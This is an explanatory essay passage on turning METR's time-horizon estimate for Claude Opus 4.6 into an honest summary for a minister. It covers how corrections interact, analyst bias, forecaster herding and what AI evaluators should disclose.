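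The figure for failed attempts comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026). METR averages only the times of people who finished a task. Those who failed would probably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes the tasks look shorter than they are. The percentages describe time horizons in general, not Opus 4.6, and an AI wrote nearly all the code, so they deserve less weight until someone checks them. But failed attempts are the only quantified source of doubt that clearly points to a higher estimate. An official who overlooked them might conclude that the true figure could only be lower than 12 hours.

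ErnestScribbler also compared two kinds of error in the human times. Allowing for random errors widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors in different tasks partly cancel out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 12-hour estimate anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Such an error could arise if METR's testers were all slower than typical professionals. It would multiply every model's horizon by about the same factor, which helps explain why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

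The last row has no number because the comparisons with real work concern other models or the 80% standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six later models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on its capability index. An official can't turn these results into a percentage for Opus 4.6, but she can tell the minister what kind of work METR's tests leave out.

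### Why the corrections cannot be added up

METR's results show why applying all the corrections in the table one after another gives the wrong answer. On its own, the correction for errors in human times (SIMEX) lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate by 36%. Using a single slope for all models lowers it by about 30%, and dropping the public tasks lowers it by 40%. METR also recalculated the horizon with several of these changes made together.

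| Changes | Adding the percentages | Multiplying the reductions | METR's recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times and single slope | 4 h | 5 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Human times and private tasks only | 2 h 50 min | 4 h 35 min | 5 h 20 min |
| All three | Below zero | 3 h 10 min | 5 h 36 min |

Together, the first two corrections lower the estimate by about as much as the larger one does alone, probably because both address the same problem. Errors in the human times blur the point at which a model begins to fail, which flattens the fitted curve and lengthens a strong model's estimated 50% horizon. Using one slope for all models prevents much of this flattening and leaves little for the other correction to remove.

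Dropping the public tasks overlaps less with the other changes, and the amount of overlap can't be worked out from the separate percentages. The only safe method is to make all the changes together and refit the curve. The same applies to the increase of 28–47% for failed human attempts. An official should not multiply it by METR's corrected 7 hours 38 minutes, because both figures depend on the human times. Without a joint recalculation, she should report the results separately.

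### Checking the analysts

METR could not have chosen its logistic method to get a striking headline figure for Opus 4.6, because it had published the method in March 2025, almost a year before it tested the model. It did correct the regularisation mistake after seeing the result, but the correction made the figure less striking.

METR's alternative analyses were done after the published estimate. Their author knew that estimate, did not spend long on each method, and warned that some might contain mistakes. The analyses show how much the estimate can change with the method, but the most common result is not necessarily the best. METR also publishes its code and raw data, so people with different expectations can try other methods. Fithian, for example, reported estimates that predicted results better in cross-validation.

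METR's intervals have no hit rate in the usual sense, because nobody observes the true horizon. A weaker check is whether a new measurement of the same model falls inside the old interval. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, well within the original interval of roughly 2 to 20 hours. However, the two suites shared many tasks, so this check was easy to pass.

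### The finished summary

The official can now replace her sentence about 14-hour tasks:

> Claude Opus 4.6 is probably below our 40-hour threshold for extra safeguards, but METR's test tasks were too short for us to be sure. METR, a non-profit, measured how long a software task must be before the model fails as often as it succeeds. That length is probably between 5 and 60 hours of work for a skilled newcomer, with a best estimate of 12. The range is wide because METR had few long tasks and none over 30 hours. Most checks of the method gave a lower estimate, about 8 hours, but one gave a higher estimate. The tasks involved no teamwork. In our judgement, there is about a 1 in 10 chance that the true figure exceeds 40 hours. We recommend a provisional exemption and a test with longer tasks.

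Everything in the first paragraph except the comparison with the threshold comes from a row in the table of doubts or from METR's description of its tests. The "1 in 10" comes from neither, so it belongs with the judgements. The official might arrive at it by treating the upper half of METR's interval as half of a bell curve, measured in doublings. One standard deviation is then log₂(60.6/12)/1.96, or 1.19 doublings, and 40 hours is log₂(40/12), or 1.74 doublings, above the best estimate. This gives about a 7% chance of exceeding 40 hours.

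That calculation depends on the best estimate used. With the same spread, the chance is about 3% if the best estimate is 8 hours and 16% if it is 17.6 hours, the figure after the largest increase for failed human attempts. The calculation also assumes that a confidence interval can be treated as a statement of probability. "About 1 in 10" is a reasonable choice between 3% and 16%, but another analyst could reasonably choose 5%. Ideally, two analysts would each write down a figure before seeing the other's, and the summary would give both if they differed much.

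Testing a summary on a dozen colleagues is enough to find common misreadings, such as the belief that the model works alone for 12 hours. If one reader in five misunderstands a sentence, the chance that at least one of 12 colleagues will do so is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. Comparing two wordings takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in correct answers, researchers need about 90 readers for each version. They can use the same 180 readers to test the order of the figures, if half of each group reads the range first and the other half reads the best estimate first.

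### When judgement enters through the model

Some biases don't appear in the wording because they have influenced the analysis itself. An analyst may prefer the statistical model that gives the answer she expected. If she expects AI to disappoint, she can use a single slope and report 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. If she also drops the public tasks, the figure is about 5 hours 45 minutes. She can defend both choices, since the single slope predicted missing results best and an AI model might have been exposed to the public tasks. A colleague who expects rapid progress can defend 12 hours by pointing to the published method. Each number comes from a reasonable analysis, so the number alone can't show that either person was biased.

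Researchers can measure how much freedom analysts had by running every reasonable combination of choices and showing where the reported result falls, or by giving the same data to many analysts. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect. Silberzahn and colleagues had recorded the analysts' beliefs in advance, so they could check whether these explained the variation. The beliefs did not readily explain it, so a wide spread of results is not proof of wishful thinking.

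Another method is to hide the answer until the analyst has made her choices. Particle physicists sometimes do this by adding a secret number to their results. METR's formula would allow something similar, because it uses only the ratio of a task's length to the horizon. If a colleague multiplied all the human completion times by a secret factor, the fitted horizon would change by the same factor, while the slope and the quality of the fit would stay the same. With a different secret factor for each curve, an analyst could see which curve predicted best without knowing which gave the longest horizon. This would not work for choices that depend on actual hours, such as treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task.

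### When a guess becomes data

Once a researcher's estimate of a task's length is in METR's data file, the analysis treats it like a timed result. The estimate is still one person's judgement, and an earlier number or a model's success on the task could have influenced it.

The random part of this error is measurable. METR describes the errors in natural logarithms, with a standard deviation of 1.05 for a researcher's estimate and 0.78 for one person's timed attempt. If errors follow a bell curve on this scale, 80% of them are within a factor of

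e^(1.28 × s)

where s is the standard deviation. This gives METR's factors of about 4 for estimates and 3 for single timings. Averaging the times of n people divides s by √n, so four timed attempts would reduce the factor to about 1.6. By this measure, one estimate is worth only about half a timed attempt, because 0.78²/1.05² is 0.55.

A consistent bias is harder to find. For some tasks, METR has both a researcher's estimate and a later timed result, and comparing them can show whether researchers usually guess too high or too low. But someone finished every one of those tasks, while some tasks with only an estimate were too hard for everyone who tried them. Researchers who guess well on the finished tasks might still guess badly on the unfinished ones. METR could ask several people to estimate the unfinished tasks separately, without telling them how the AI systems had done. That would reveal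 disagreement and prevent one source of bias, but it could not reveal an error that they all shared. A summary can at least state how many of the long tasks have estimated times.

### When forecasters copy one another

Forecasters can come to agree more closely without learning anything new. In an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), 144 students estimated facts about Switzerland several times. When they could see one another's answers, their estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017) later found that groups could improve by exchanging estimates when nobody was especially influential. Discussion can therefore be useful, but closer agreement is not evidence that the estimates have improved.

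AI forecasters can also copy indirectly by using the same data. Naam points out that many famous charts of AI progress use the same concept and data as METR's. For example, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete 30- to 40-hour tasks. Naam groups Todd's chart with METR's and with the 2025 forecast by the leaders of the AI Futures Project. A briefing that cited all three as independent sources would exaggerate the evidence.

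An organiser can measure the effect of copying by collecting private estimates, with sources, before any discussion. If the forecasters' dates have a standard deviation of four years before the discussion and one year after it, the summary should report both figures. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser can check whether the average also became more accurate. METR's correction in March 2026 offers another test, because a forecaster who changed her dates in response relies on METR's chart, even if she describes her method as independent.

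### When only the analyst can see the evidence

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three findings from METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic, and they look equally solid when listed together. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Staff who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

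The first of these is a measurement, and the last comes from informal polls and interviews. METR's conclusion about the cause is a judgement, so the summary's writer should put "METR judges that AI caused most of the acceleration" and add that some of the evidence is secret. The ministry could also ask a second reviewer with access to the full report to form a view before reading METR's conclusion. If the reviewer agreed with METR, that would be some evidence that the conclusion did not depend on one team's expectations.

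### Adjusting the wording for readers' biases

The official's summary gives the range before the best estimate and mentions failure as well as success, because readers may otherwise focus only on one number or one way of framing the result. She chose this wording for its effect on the minister, which some people would call manipulation.

In the writer's defence, any wording influences readers, if only because something has to come first. A writer who ignores what is known about readers still influences them, but without knowing how. Wei also warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and nobody reacts to the total increase. Showing the minister the change over several models would help her notice the real increase.

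But Wei goes further and recommends choosing which capabilities to test by whether a demonstration would make policymakers pay attention and act, even if other capabilities are more worrying in isolation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. By that standard, giving both frames is not manipulative, because it gives the reader more to reflect on. Choosing a result mainly because it will alarm people is much closer to manipulation, even if every word is true. Wei's advice is easier to defend where it means testing capabilities that policymakers can do something about.

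Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that dramatic presentation can also backfire. Alarming results attract media attention and can even suit developers, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. If developers then release the model and nothing bad happens, sceptics can cite the false alarm to dismiss later warnings. Leicht also describes a "rabbit-duck problem", in which people read the same result in opposite ways. When a model does something dangerous in a test, worried readers focus on its ability to do so, while sceptics focus on the fact that testers prompted it. Wording that offsets one reader's bias may therefore worsen another's.

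Changing the numbers is worse than changing the words. Suppose the official believes that ministers overrate AI, so she writes 9 hours instead of 12. An adviser who expects officials to exaggerate takes off another quarter and tells the minister "about 7". The minister now has an estimate that neither of them holds, and nobody can later check the official's accuracy because she never recorded what she believed.

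A defensible rule is that the official may adjust the presentation but not the estimate, and should try to give the minister an accurate belief rather than steer the decision. Suppose the analysts put the chance of exceeding 40 hours at 10%. If readers of one version of the summary think the chance is 2% on average, and readers of another think it is 9%, the second version is better, whichever way it moves the minister's decision. The official should also be willing to explain her choice of presentation in public. A standing note such as "we always give the range first, because people tend to remember only the first number" would let the minister object to that choice.

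If the official wants the minister to act, she can say so in a separate recommendation. Leicht would like every evaluation to lead to a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". He would also like evaluations to include a statement of whether the result matters for the current model or only for the trend. He accepts that this goes beyond the usual role of testing organisations and that someone else may have to make the recommendation.

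### What evaluators should disclose

An official can fill in a table of doubts only if the evaluators have published the necessary information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, sets out a minimum. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a more automated system that gathers published information about tests, results and models into one record.

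| Information | Canadian guidance | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Evaluator states it | Taken from the benchmark's documentation |
| Model settings | Evaluator states them | Recorded, with a warning if any are missing |
| Doubt about the score | Confidence interval for almost every evaluation | Warning when set-ups differ or organisations report different scores |
| Evaluator's interests | Evaluator declares any relationship with the developer | Label shows whether the developer ran the test |
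| Choices fixed in advance | Not requested | In the framework, but left to separate preregistration records |

The last row shows a weakness in both for anyone trying to separate evidence from judgement. A reader could know every setting without knowing whether the analysts had tried one method or twelve. Reuel and colleagues left out such decisions because evaluators rarely publish them and because extra forms might put people off. It would help to add a line stating how many analyses the team ran and which one it had chosen beforehand.

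Published evaluation results usually lack even basic information. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

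The Canadian guidance also covers what evaluators should keep secret, including dangerous test questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and questions that a future model might train on if they were published. It suggests giving more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public. A ministry may therefore be able to obtain information for its table that it can't publish.

Disclosure does not guarantee that readers will understand. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, and describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. That isn't quite right, because a second set of 100 questions would have its own chance variation, so its score would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time. An official who relied on the description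 would be more surprised than they should be if a repeat test gave 73%.

Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that a lack of technical detail rarely holds leaders back, and that highly technical results without context can make interpretation harder. An "11% hallucination rate", for example, is hard to interpret without knowing what it is 11% of, for which users and under what conditions. Leaders often need a simple "gist" about value and risk, such as whether a tool saves staff time or creates extra checking. The paper draws on research into how experts communicate with lay people, but it does not test the argument on officials. It also introduces FRAME, a forum that runs sponsor-funded real-world trials, so Schwartz and Waters have an interest in the conclusion.

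Their argument is a good reason to leave the table of doubts out of the minister's paragraph, but someone should still make the table. "AI is getting twice as good" is also a gist, and only someone with the details can show what is wrong with it. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a useful evaluation needs information about what the testers did, context that explains what the result means, and some way for it to change what people do. *Evaluation Cards*, which he co-wrote, mainly supplies the information. The minister's paragraph should supply the context and the choice of action, with the table attached so her advisers can check where each sentence came from.
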